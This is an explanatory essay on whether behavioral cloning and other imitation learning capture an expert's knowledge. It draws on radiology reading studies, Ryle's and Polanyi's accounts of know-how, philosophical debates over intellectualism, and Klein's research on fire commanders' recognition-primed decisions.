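# Whether imitating expert behavior preserves the knowledge behind it

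## What an expert knows and what a record of decisions keeps

Imitation learning is a family of machine learning methods in which a system learns a task from records of how someone skilled performed it, which may include a driver's steering, a doctor's treatment decisions or a writer's sentences. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) trace the approach back to the late 1980s in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. Much of its appeal is practical, because people can often demonstrate a task easily when they would struggle to write down a measure of success for it (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*).

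A model that has learned in this way may give the same answers as the expert, but that does not show whether it has the knowledge that produced them. In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished know-that, knowledge of facts, from know-how, knowledge of how to do something. A medical student can know that a lung tumor shows up as a pale patch on an X-ray and still be unable to find one. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, added in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He called knowledge tacit when a person can use it but cannot fully state it. Most people recognize a friend's face at once but could not tell a stranger how to recognize it.

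Early builders of expert systems struggled with tacit knowledge because they had to get specialists to spell out their rules. Imitation seems to avoid this problem, since nobody has to state the rules if a model can learn the link between situations and decisions. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes this as a renewed hope among AI developers. Whether the hope is justified depends on how much of the expert's knowledge gets into the recorded decisions.

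### What goes into reading one chest film

Rogers (1996), in *A Study of Visual Reasoning in Medical Diagnosis*, asked eight radiologists, six of them still in training, to think aloud while they examined seven chest X-rays. One film showed a lung cancer that had spread to a rib. Rogers gives both an expert's formal report on this case and the expert's comments on it, so readers can see what the report left out.

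The report describes a large, lobed mass in the upper right chest, against the central compartment that holds the heart and the great vessels. The outlines of two of those vessels are still visible, and the expert thinks the mass is probably towards the back. The fifth rib on the left is partly destroyed. The expert concludes that the patient has carcinoma with a distant metastasis.

The comments add that carcinoma is the first thing to consider when a patient of this age has a lobed mass, although a hamartoma, which is a benign growth, could look similar. The destroyed rib settles the diagnosis as carcinoma, but the destruction is easy to miss because the front end of another rib lies over it on the film. The expert also admits that the report should have included the fact that the mass contained no calcium deposits.

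Five of the eight radiologists noticed something wrong with that rib, three of them correctly identified a bone lesion, and only two used it to reach the right diagnosis. Seeing a cue, identifying it and using it in the diagnosis are evidently separate steps, and Rogers found radiologists who failed at each.

Readers' expectations guide which cues they look for. In another of Rogers's cases, a reader noticed a slightly large heart, connected it with a cough that brings up pink froth, thought of heart failure and looked for fluid in the lungs. *Radiology Expertise in Diagnosing Frontal and Lateral Chest Radiographs* (Toonsi, 2018) compared 12 experts with 11 novices as they thought aloud. Both groups listed about as many items, but the experts tended to follow one finding to the next. For example, after noticing that a patient had lost a breast to surgery, more experts than novices checked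 whether the surgeon had also removed lymph nodes from the armpit. This fits the account in *Radiological Expertise and Its Acquisition* (Lesgold, Glaser and colleagues, 1984) that experts have a mental model of the body's structures and of what disease does to them. The same paper reports that novices were more likely to hold on to a bad reading when the patient's history contradicted it.

Some of a radiologist's expectations come from outside the image, and the evidence on how much they matter is mixed. In *Seeing isn't necessarily believing* (2020), misleading case notes cut diagnostic accuracy by about 40 percent among both experienced and less experienced radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists Accurately Identify Abnormalities, Ignore Expectations* describes a chest X-ray study in which advance information did not sway expert readers. However, the lesions were simulated, and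 a radiologist commenting on the study doubted how far it would generalize. Case notes can therefore change a reading under some conditions, and nobody can reconstruct such a reading from the image alone.

Goals are harder to observe. The most common false alarm among Toonsi's experts was a "lung opacity", a pale area in the lung, while among novices it was a blunted angle between the ribs and the diaphragm. Toonsi suggests that the experts were intent on catching serious diseases, which often appear as opacities. If that is right, some of their errors reflect a judgment that missing a serious disease is worse than raising a false alarm. The error counts do not prove this interpretation.

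Other people also contribute to an expert's decision. According to Toonsi, a radiologist in training combines the film with the patient's earlier images and clinical information from the physician who ordered it, then discusses the draft report with a senior colleague before finalizing it. Radiologists still consult each other after training. Lebovitz and colleagues mention impromptu meetings and phone calls in which radiologists debate a case until they agree.

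Even a transcript of all this would be incomplete. In *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice*, Yoon, Boutis and colleagues (2020) recorded medical students and physicians with radiology training as they read X-rays of children's elbows. They identified four kinds of thinking: an immediate overall impression, a purposeful search, the application of a rule, and comparison with an earlier case. The physicians used the first three more often than the students did. A textbook can include the rules, but an immediate impression is closer to what Polanyi meant, because people reading an X-ray can report having one without being able to say what in the image produced it.

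### What the record contains

An expert record is the set of examples from which a model learns. Each example pairs a situation with the decision an expert made in it. In radiology, the pair is usually an image and a label. Lebovitz and colleagues examined one tool that assigns two chest X-rays, one from the front and one from the side, to one of 14 disease categories. Four radiologists made the diagnoses used as its labels.

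Developers call such an answer a ground-truth label and treat it as correct in training and evaluation. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) explains that ground truth ordinarily means information known to be true from objective evidence. In AI, the term refers to whatever the training data gives as the right answer. Labels for medical images may come from radiology reports, laboratory results or patients' later outcomes, and SIIM, a society for imaging informatics, describes each of these sources as often imperfect.

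Set against the reading of the lung cancer film, a pair of image and label looks like this:

| Part of the decision | What the image and label contain |
|---|---|
| Cues | Every visible cue, with no sign of which ones the expert used |
| Goals | Nothing direct, though the list of categories reflects somebody's purpose |
| Expectations | Nothing, unless the record also stores the patient's age and history |
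| Rejected options | Nothing; the hamartoma has disappeared |
| Doubts | Nothing; a hesitant "carcinoma" and a confident one are the same label |
| Colleagues consulted | At most the answer they agreed on |

The table mixes two kinds of loss. The destroyed rib is still visible in the image, and a model trained on enough films may learn to use it even though no label mentions it. The same could be true of cues that radiologists use but cannot name, so it is reasonable to hope that imitation can capture some tacit knowledge. But if an earlier film decided the case and the record does not include it, a model can at best find something in the current image that correlates with what the earlier film showed.

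Developers could store the full report, which would restore the location of the mass and the explicit mention of the rib. The record would still omit the hamartoma and the lack of calcium, because the expert mentioned them only in the comments.

### Behavioral cloning

The simplest way to learn from an expert record is behavioral cloning: training a model by supervised learning to output the action the expert took in each recorded situation. The field writes *s* for the situation, or state, and *a* for the action. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps a situation to an action, whether a person wrote the rule or a machine learned it. Most learned policies give probabilities, and π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action *a* in situation *s*. For a record of N pairs, behavioral cloning chooses

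π̂ = arg min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ −log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Training aims to find the policy with the lowest average penalty among those the model can represent. The penalty on each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's choice, so it is zero for full agreement and large for confident disagreement. Suppose the label on a film is "carcinoma". With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.11 if the model gave carcinoma a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

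Under this formula, the model's probabilities reflect how often experts chose each label, but not how unsure each expert was. Suppose many films look alike to the model. If radiologists labeled 80 percent of them "carcinoma" and the rest "benign", the model minimizes its penalty by giving carcinoma a probability of 0.8. If every radiologist was instead 80 percent sure of carcinoma and so wrote "carcinoma" each time, the model minimizes its penalty by giving carcinoma a probability of 1. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that a related technique, knowledge distillation, avoids this loss by training one network on another's full set of probabilities. Human experts rarely record such probabilities.

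The formula also has no term for the expert's reasons, so two models that assign the same probabilities get the same score, however differently they arrive at them. It has no term for consequences either, so missing a tumor adds no more to the penalty than missing a healed fracture, unless the developers add weights of their own. Foster and colleagues set up the problem so that the learner observes no reward and the expert may follow any policy, good or bad. If the radiologists in the record all make the same mistake, the model with the lowest penalty will make it too.

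The average also covers only recorded situations. A situation unlike those in the expert record is off-distribution, and the formula does not directly constrain what the model does there. For a radiology tool, this could be a film from an unfamiliar machine or a disease that no label covers. In tasks with many steps, such as driving, a model can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own small errors.

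A cloned model may still have knowledge that its training didn't require. A large and varied record may be very hard to predict without learning some of the structure that experts rely on. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis argue that by learning patterns in an expert's behavior, a model gets better at unseen situations that share structure with the recorded ones. How far this goes has to be tested, because a model with a low penalty could have either a deep or a shallow grasp of chest disease.

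### Reproduction, adaptation and revision

Asking whether an imitator "has" the expert's knowledge runs together three demands that need different evidence.

Reproduction means repeating expert decisions on familiar kinds of cases. For the chest tool, the natural test is a set of new films from the same hospitals and the same mix of patients, labeled by the same kind of radiologist. Behavioral cloning directly targets this ability, and a high score on such a test shows that the tool has it.

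Adaptation means acting well on new cases, which includes noticing that a case is new. A radiologist who moves to a hospital with older equipment soon learns to allow for poorer images. One who sees a shadow that fits no familiar disease can say so and ask for a scan. A model restricted to 14 categories cannot do this, however accurate it is within them. A fair test of adaptation has to change the conditions deliberately, because under the old conditions a model that only reproduces past decisions can score as well as one that adapts.

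Revision means improving the practice itself. Radiologists change what counts as abnormal when new evidence arrives or when a label turns out not to suit its purpose. Lebovitz and colleagues observed physicians preparing to try out the chest tool, which was meant to move urgent films to the front of the queue. The physicians decided to relabel an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which affected how many cases would move up. They could make this change because they knew what the labels were for. A model that had cloned the old labels would have kept flagging enlarged hearts, and its training objective would have counted that as correct. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe replication as the main aim of imitation learning and do not expect it to discover better strategies, although they include some methods that try to improve on a flawed expert.

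A system can have some of the three without the others. It might read familiar films perfectly but fail on films from a new machine, or it might handle the new machine but have no way to notice that its categories are out of date.

### Imitation and outcome-based training

A model can also learn from whether an action succeeded, rather than whether it matched an expert's. In the usual form of this outcome-based training, reinforcement learning, the model tries its own actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model can therefore find moves that no expert has made, and a habit shared by all the experts is reinforced only if it works.

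In medicine, the distinction between imitating experts and learning from outcomes is not always clear. The chest tool learned from radiologists' diagnoses. A mammography tool at the same hospital learned from the results of biopsies performed within 120 days of the image, so its target was closer to what was in the breast than to a radiologist's reading of it. The tool still learned from a fixed record and tried nothing for itself, but it was not copying the radiologist's decision. For many diagnoses no such check exists, and "success" can only mean agreement with another expert. A model rewarded for that agreement is still learning to match expert judgment.

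Today's large language models combine both kinds of training. Developers first train them to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of mostly human writing. This fits the cloning formula, with the text so far as the situation and the next piece as the action, which is why Foster and colleagues treat text generation as a case of imitation learning. Later training includes more imitation, on worked examples, but also uses people's ratings of the model's answers and tasks with results a computer can check, such as a program that has to pass its tests or a mathematics problem with a known solution. Robotics has a similar mixture. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, list both demonstrations and feedback from real execution among the sources from which robots learn.

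Language models are therefore not pure imitators, which makes their abilities hard to use as evidence about imitation. If a model repairs a kind of software fault that no programmer in its training data had met, the skill may come from the human code it first learned to predict, or from later practice in which only working repairs were rewarded. Testing only the final model can't distinguish these sources, but comparing it with the same model before the outcome-based stage can help.

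## Whether reliable performance counts as know-how

A model that agreed with radiologists on every familiar kind of film would pass any test of whether it reproduces their readings. Whether it would also know how to read a chest X-ray depends on what know-how is, which philosophers dispute. Anti-intellectualists hold that know-how is an ability. Intellectualists hold that it is a form of know-that, so a skilled person knows some truth about how to do the task. Ryle, who gave anti-intellectualism its modern form, set conditions that mere copying does not meet, even though his view looks like the easier standard for a machine.

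### Ryle's regress argument

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, argued against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule or truth about what to do and then acting on it. On this view, a cook would have to recite the recipe inwardly before cooking.

Ryle pointed out that people do many things well without a rule they can state. A witty person makes good jokes and recognizes bad ones but cannot give a recipe for either. People also reasoned correctly long before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning, and he could extract those rules only because they did.

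Ryle's main objection to the intellectualist legend is that it leads to an infinite regress. A person can consider rules intelligently or stupidly. Suppose a man sees someone drowning. He knows thousands of rules, including cooking recipes and principles of logic, and has to think of one that bears on the situation. If choosing it intelligently required first considering a rule about which rules to consider, he would need another rule for choosing that one, and so on forever. Applying the rule raises the same problem, because no general rule covers every detail of a particular case. A soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy still has to judge how they apply to the battle in front of him.

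The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a related argument that Ryle adapted from Lewis Carroll in a 1946 paper. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Further statements will not help, because the student lacks the ability to draw the inference.

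Intellectualists have answers to the regress argument. Ginet observed in 1975 that a person leaving a room can use their knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, and do so without thinking about it. If people can use know-that without first contemplating it, there is no regress. Other philosophers have rebuilt the argument without the contemplation step, and Stanley replies to one such version that it would create the same regress for Ryle's own account. So the argument does not refute every form of intellectualism. It works better against the narrower idea that a skilled person is always consulting rules.

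### Habit and skill

Ryle's own examples show that he took know-how to require more than the ability to perform well, although readers often think he equated the two. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls either intelligent. Ryle reserves that word for the people responsible for the performance. A skilled performer satisfies the standards for a performance, as the seal does, but also applies them. Such a performer is "ready to detect and correct lapses", builds on successes and learns from other people's examples.

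Ryle distinguishes habits, in which each performance is "a replica of its predecessors", from intelligent practices, in which earlier performances modify later ones. Adults walk along a pavement from habit, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark is still learning to walk in those conditions and has to try things out, avoid repeating mistakes and reuse any trick that works. Drill instills habits by repetition. Training includes some drill, but also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgment.

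Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, discuss another of Ryle's examples, a child who can recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end. In Ryle's view, the child has barely begun to learn them. A child who has learned them can answer multiplication questions picked at random, or work out how many toes there are in a room with six people. Ryle also thought that a person can show the same know-how in many ways. Someone who knows how to tie a knot can usually spot another person's mistake in tying it, and can tell from a bad knot what error caused it.

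Bäckström and Gustafsson argue that Ryle was not a behaviorist trying to reduce skill to patterns of response. They also found that Stanley, a leading intellectualist, had misquoted him. Ryle wrote approvingly of the everyday remark that a person who acts intelligently is thinking about what he is doing, but Stanley misquoted the sentence so that it attributed the remark to the intellectualists Ryle was attacking. Ryle believed that a tennis player absorbed in a game is thinking all the time, whereas Hubert Dreyfus held that people stop relying on judgment once a skill becomes effortless.

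Behavioral cloning meets these standards only in part. A chest-film tool trained by cloning has learned from many varied films and can label new ones, so it does more than the child who recites. During training, its errors also lead to changes in the model, somewhat as a teacher's criticism changes a pupil. But if the developers stop updating the model when training ends, it will keep making the same mistake on the same film. It cannot notice a lapse, and its earlier performances no longer modify its later ones. Even if the tool were as accurate as a radiologist, Ryle would have had reason to call this a complicated habit, because his idea of know-how includes adaptation and at least a modest form of revision.

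### Know-how as knowledge of a way

Stanley and Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001. On their account, a woman knows how to swim if there is some way of swimming that she knows to be a way for her to swim. Part of their evidence is grammatical, since "Marie knows how to play the piano" looks like a statement that Marie knows an answer to the question of how she could play it. Critics reply that other languages work differently. French speakers say that Marie "knows to swim", and Russian has a separate verb for knowing how.

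In *Skill in Epistemology II*, Pavese defends the grammatical argument but thinks there is a better one. She says both sides accept that know-how involves being able to do something intentionally. On many accounts, a person who acts intentionally has a plan, which includes a belief about how to do the thing. If those accounts are right, know-how requires a belief as well as an ability. Setiya objects that someone recovering from a hand injury might clench a fist intentionally without believing the attempt would work. One reply is that the person must at least have thought there was some chance of success.

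An obvious difficulty for intellectualism is that people can know the right fact and still be unable to act on it. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and says truthfully, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil now knows of a way to swim, but might still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the pupil has the knowledge in the wrong form. Know-how requires knowing the way under a "practical mode of presentation", rather than as something one has watched. Several critics find this notion obscure, and Koethe suspects that it reintroduces know-how under another name.

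To clarify the notion, Pavese compares it to a computer program, which divides a task into operations the machine can already perform and specifies how to combine them. She proposes that people represent a task practically when they represent it through instructions they can carry out, and she calls such a representation a practical sense. A person who has one for swimming can swim because she can perform each part and put the parts together, whereas the pupil beside the pool has only a picture of the whole.

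A neural network does not meet this condition merely because it runs on a computer. Pavese uses programs to explain the form that practical knowledge takes, but intellectualists still require the knower to know that a certain way of doing the task is a way of doing it. For the chest tool, this would mean having an internal representation of how to reach a diagnosis, in steps the tool can perform, and something like a belief that those steps lead to a diagnosis. A low penalty in behavioral cloning cannot establish this, because a table that stored every recorded film beside its label would match the record perfectly without representing any method of diagnosis.

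### Reliable ability without know-how

Critics of anti-intellectualism have looked for cases in which someone has a reliable ability but lacks know-how. Carter and Czarnecki, in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*, examine several of these cases and argue that none succeeds. The ability has to be reliable, since few would say that a person who opens one lock in a thousand attempts knows how to pick locks.

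Bengson and Moffett imagine Irina, a novice skater who is badly mistaken about how to do a jump called the salchow. She thinks she should take off from the front outside edge of one skate, not the back inside edge, which is correct. She also has a neurological abnormality that makes her movements differ from what she thinks she is doing. Whenever she attempts the jump in her mistaken way, she performs it correctly without noticing the difference. Bengson and Moffett conclude that Irina is reliably able to do a salchow but does not know how.

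Carter and Czarnecki agree that Irina doesn't know how, but deny that the ability is hers. They compare her with a man in an older thought experiment who unknowingly has a device in his head that makes him announce the correct temperature. His accuracy seems to come from the device rather than from any ability of his own. Following the philosopher John Greco, they argue that an ability belongs to an agent only if it works together with the rest of the agent's psychology. This one doesn't, because Irina's abnormality bypasses her beliefs about what she is doing.

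They also consider a reading in which the abnormality only keeps Irina from discovering her false belief, and her body performs the jump without its help. They compare her to an imagined Chopin who believes one note in the "Minute Waltz" should be an A rather than an E, but never attends to that belief when he plays. It would be strange to deny that he knows how to play the piece, and they say it is equally hard, on this reading, to deny that Irina knows how to do the jump.

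In another case, Sally, a hiker with very poor eyesight, is caught in an avalanche, mistakes the snow for water and starts to swim. She survives because swimming motions happen to be a way of escaping an avalanche. Carter and Czarnecki reply that her ability is suited to water and has not yet become an ability to escape avalanches. An imitator could similarly succeed outside its training distribution by treating a new situation as a familiar one that happens to call for the same action. A single success of this kind would be poor evidence that the imitator had adapted.

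Bengson and Moffett's remaining example is Chris, who is good with her hands and wants to build a kytoon, a kite filled with gas. She does not yet know how, but she will find instructions online and follow them successfully. They say that she is already reliably able to build one. Carter and Czarnecki answer with the example of Wesley, who remembers one line of a Churchill speech and will soon find the rest on a piece of paper blowing in the wind. Nobody would say that Wesley can recite the speech before he finds the paper. If Carter and Czarnecki are right, being able to look up a procedure does not mean that a language model already knows how to perform it.

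The cases closest to imitation involve people who produce the right behavior without knowing what it is. Pavese cites one from Carr, in which a person makes a series of arm movements that happens to spell out a well-known elegy in semaphore. Her own example is Miriam, who is blind from birth, extremely good with numbers and has never heard of chess. Miriam learns number rules that correspond exactly to the rules of chess. After gaining her sight, she finds a chessboard and works out two ways of applying her rules to the pieces. One gives ordinary chess, and the other swaps the roles of the king and queen. Miriam can follow both sets of rules, but Pavese argues that she doesn't know how to play chess until someone tells her which set is chess.

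Carter and Czarnecki reply that Miriam cannot intend to play chess, so she lacks the relevant ability as well as the know-how. On this reply, her case is not a counterexample to anti-intellectualism. As they acknowledge, anti-intellectualists must then explain how people act on intentions, and intellectualists will say that any such explanation must mention beliefs.

Carter and Czarnecki claim only that these cases fail to refute the view that know-how is ability. In defending that view, they distinguish an agent's ability from a mere disposition, such as a glass's capacity to withstand a child's grip. Anti-intellectualists who draw this distinction can't infer that a machine has know-how from its accuracy alone. They also need to know how its successful behavior relates to the rest of the system.

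### Philosophers on machine learning

Gillies (2024), in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, sets a lower standard and concludes that deep neural networks do produce know-how. He says one can find out whether a child knows how to play chess just by challenging her to a game. He lists tasks on which networks had approached or surpassed human performance by 2018, including image classification, speech recognition and the board game Go. People who can do these things have know-how, so he sees no reason to deny it to the networks. It doesn't matter to him that nobody can follow a network's workings in detail, because people often can't explain their own skills either.

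Gillies raises an objection to his own view. Changing a few pixels in a photograph of an elephant, too slightly for a person to notice, can make a network classify it as a car. He treats such errors mainly as a practical matter, harmless where a person checks the output and more serious in driving. For Ryle, they would bear on whether the network has know-how. If know-how means being prepared for varied conditions, a network that misclassifies the photograph after such a small change has less of it than its score suggests.

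Gillies argues that networks generally lack "knowledge with a rationale", meaning knowledge that a wider theory explains and supports. In an example he takes from Leibniz, the ancient Greeks and Romans always saw night and day follow each other within 24 hours, but would have been wrong to conclude that this happens everywhere, since it doesn't in the far north. More observations from the same places would not have corrected them. Astronomical theory explains the pattern and shows where it fails. Gillies argues that people can rarely connect a network's results to theory in this way, because they cannot understand the network. He allows for partial exceptions, following Sullivan, who notes that developers may understand the data well enough to know roughly how a model trained on it works.

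Otsuka, whom Gillies quotes, draws a similar distinction on different grounds. He thinks it would be hard to deny that deep learning models have some "animal knowledge", which comes from direct responses to the environment. He is less sure that they have "reflective knowledge", which includes an understanding of how one's belief fits into a larger whole. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, suggests that on Polanyi's view even primitive organisms might have tacit knowledge. If so, a system may have tacit knowledge while lacking most of what makes a human expert useful.

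The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that critics often judge networks against a flattering picture of human thought, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". He argues that human decisions are opaque too. Gillies accepts this for skills such as recognizing images, but points out that a judge must give clear reasons that an appeal court can examine. In a clip on the podcast Brain Inspired, Buckner also rejects the common description of deep learning as a return to behaviorism.

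In the conference abstract *Knowing How in the Age of Machines*, Lavagnoli Gonzalez asks whether deep learning systems have genuine practical knowledge or "mere rote skills". This applies Ryle's contrast between skill and habit to machines. She hypothesizes that the opacity of networks reflects Ryle's point that people can know how to do something without being able to explain the rules. That would answer the objection that opaque systems can't have know-how, but it offers little positive support, because something without know-how may also be unable to explain what it does, as when a parrot repeats a joke.

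### What would count as evidence

For Gillies, the chest tool would need to read new films successfully, though it could fail occasionally. Ryle would want a wider range of performances. He says we can tell whether a soldier hit a bull's-eye by skill or luck by watching how the soldier shoots when the wind strengthens or the target moves, whether later shots get closer after a miss, and what advice the soldier gives a neighbor. Similar evidence for the tool would include how it reads films from an older machine, whether it can find the error in another reader's report, and whether it improves after correction. An observer could collect all of this without examining how the tool works inside.

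Carter and Czarnecki's requirement concerns how the ability fits with everything else the system does. A tool that only labels films has almost no other abilities for this one to work with. With a language model that reads films, we can examine more, such as whether its reading affects its later answers and the follow-up scan it recommends. Their Chopin example suggests that an incorrect explanation of the reading would not by itself disprove the model's know-how, provided the explanation played no part in the reading.

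For an intellectualist, good performance is indirect evidence of what the system represents. Researchers could look inside a model for a representation of the task's steps, alter it, and check whether the model's behavior changed to match. They could also adapt Miriam's case by teaching a model both ordinary chess and the version with the king and queen swapped, then asking it to play chess. If it consistently played the right game, that would show it can connect the rules with the request, which Miriam cannot do until someone tells her which game is chess. An intellectualist could accept that result and still deny that the model has any beliefs about chess.

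## How experts recognize situations and notice what is wrong

Ryle's skilled performer is ready to notice a lapse, which requires some idea of how things should be going. The psychologist Gary Klein thinks experts get that idea by recognizing the situation, which lets them know what to expect as well as what to do. If he is right, a record of what experts did leaves out the expectations they use to notice trouble.

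### Fire commanders who rarely compared options

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) studied how fire commanders choose a course of action when they may have only seconds. The researchers interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a challenging incident from beginning to end, then went back over it with the interviewers, who drew up a timeline and asked what the officer had seen, wanted and considered at each point. The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have taken more than one course of action.

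Klein and colleagues found that the commanders seldom compared options. At 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81 percent, the commanders recognized the situation as a familiar type and did what they normally did in such situations. At another 11, they faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a response. They deliberately compared options at only 18, or less than 12 percent. In standard theories of decision making, people list their options, score each one on several criteria and pick the best. Klein and colleagues had doubted that commanders had time for this and had expected them to compare only two options.

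Even then, they usually based their decision on a single consideration, such as safety or speed. During a gas leak, one officer debated whether to break into an empty house and decided against it because he knew the public thought of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". The commanders reported making about 78 percent of their decisions in under a minute, not counting the time they spent sizing up the situation.

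### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In the model, a commander first matches the situation to a prototype, a general pattern built up from many similar fires. Commanders rarely thought of one particular earlier fire. One exception was an officer who saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

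A commander who recognizes the type of situation knows which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals make sense and what to try first. An observer can easily miss the goals. At a simple house fire, one commander sent his hose crew into the building, although they might have reached the flames faster by breaking a window at the back. He wanted to drive the fire out of the house, and water from the back would have pushed it further in. He might have chosen differently if the house had been empty or not worth saving.

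The commander can then check the action by imagining how it would go, which Klein calls mental simulation. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the expert goes ahead if the action seems likely to work. If not, the expert can modify it, reassess the situation or move on to the next familiar action. Experts may also skip the check.

One commander went through several rounds of this in less than a minute while rescuing a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the support of a highway sign. The standard harness fastens from the front, but she was face down, and he saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He considered attaching it from behind but decided that this would strain her back. A second kind of strap had the same problem, and he couldn't think of a simple enough way to adapt it. He then thought of the belts that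 firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He considered these options one at a time and never compared them with each other. The woman was slimmer than a firefighter in a heavy coat and slipped through the belt, luckily into the arms of a crew below. He realized only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope.

After acting, the commander compares what happens with what he expected. At a plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at what looked like the source of the smoke. If the water was reaching the fire, the smoke should have turned white within a minute. It stayed dark, so he began to doubt that he knew where the fire was and looked for a new diagnosis. Firefighters on the roof then told him that a section at the back felt spongy. He went up to feel it himself, ordered everyone off, and concluded that the fire was larger than he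 had thought and probably right underneath them.

### The floor collapse

The most striking example of a violated expectation in the interviews comes from a house fire about ten years earlier. The incident account in the original report describes the officer as a captain in charge of the crew on the first floor, though later versions often call him a lieutenant. He and his crew entered a house with smoke but no visible fire, saw flames shooting up in a room towards the back, and sprayed the flames with water.

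The water didn't cool the room. The captain usually left the ear flaps of his mask open, so he could feel that the air was extremely hot. He also noticed that the room was strangely quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he told his men to get out. The main fire was in the basement, and soon afterwards part of the floor collapsed.

The captain put his decision down to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he was responding to a mismatch between the fire and what he expected. In a typical house fire, heat and noise go together, and water that hits the fire brings the temperature down. This fire was hot and quiet because it was burning under the floor, where the water could not reach it. On this interpretation, the captain knew he had misunderstood the fire before he could explain what was happening. Noticing an anomaly is therefore a separate ability from explaining it, and noticing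 was enough here for him to get his crew out.

Klein and colleagues give two slightly different accounts of the fire. In the main text of their report, the floor fell within a minute of the crew leaving. In the fuller account, the captain was still inside when the floor of the next room fell, and he jumped out of a window. He had sent one man out for a break without telling the others, and when they thought the man was missing, the captain stayed to find out. Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* describes a red flag going up in the lieutenant's mind when the fire did not behave like others he knew. The captain did say that the fire "didn't react normally", but this version makes his reasoning sound clearer than it seems to have been at the time.

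### How far the accounts support the model

The captain had known for ten years where the fire really was, so we can't establish from his memory that the mismatch made him leave. Most of the other incidents were less than a year old, but the 81 percent figure also depends on how the researchers counted. If an officer couldn't think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might have done or suggested one themselves, and then counted the moment as a decision point. The researchers also didn't formally test whether two people would code the same interview the same way.

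Other features of the study should have made deliberate comparison easier to find. The interviewers asked first about rules and comparisons, and they chose difficult incidents, where officers had the most reason to weigh their options. The officers still insisted that they had not compared options. Klein and colleagues treat the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, say that researchers have since replicated the model in fields including military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

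Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey relied less on memory in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ* (2015). They fitted head-mounted cameras to 23 commanders from six British fire and rescue services and filmed 33 real incidents. Two researchers, both fire officers themselves, coded the footage according to whether the commander was assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. Within 24 hours, the commanders watched the footage and explained what they had been thinking. Official guidance was to assess, plan and then act, but the commanders usually went straight from assessing to acting, even when they had time to plan.

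This supports the idea that recognition can lead directly to action. It gives less support to mental simulation, because Cohen-Hatton and colleagues found little evidence that commanders thought ahead about the consequences of their actions. The result does not refute Klein's model, since a simulation lasting a few seconds might not show on film and the model allows experts to skip it. But commanders may imagine the outcome less often than the highway rescue suggests. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues also suggest that some actions may be closer to reflexes, triggered by cues that the commander has learned to associate with them.

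### Nurses who noticed infections early

Kahneman and Klein also describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. The researchers asked them about specific babies instead of general rules, and so identified a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

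Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a training program to teach new nurses the early signs. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used similar methods to study how nurses assess babies at risk of necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. She too found knowledge that was missing from current nursing texts.

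So the nurses could put at least part of their tacit knowledge into words once somebody asked the right questions. Interviews about remembered cases work well for finding such cues, but they can't show how often nurses suspected an infection in a baby who turned out to be well. The studies also suggest a problem with training a model on hospital records. If a sign is missing from the textbooks, the patient's chart may have no place to enter it either, so the record would show that a nurse asked for a blood test but not what had worried her.

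### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had mostly studied its successes, but when they set out to write about their disagreements, they found few. Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue gives the expert access to something stored in memory. The quality of an intuition therefore depends on what the expert has had a chance to learn.

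Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires a regular environment, in which cues have a stable relationship to what happens next. People also need an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn to recognize favorable bets. Fires and sick babies show early signs of what is coming, and the fire commander or nurse usually finds out soon whether a judgment was right.

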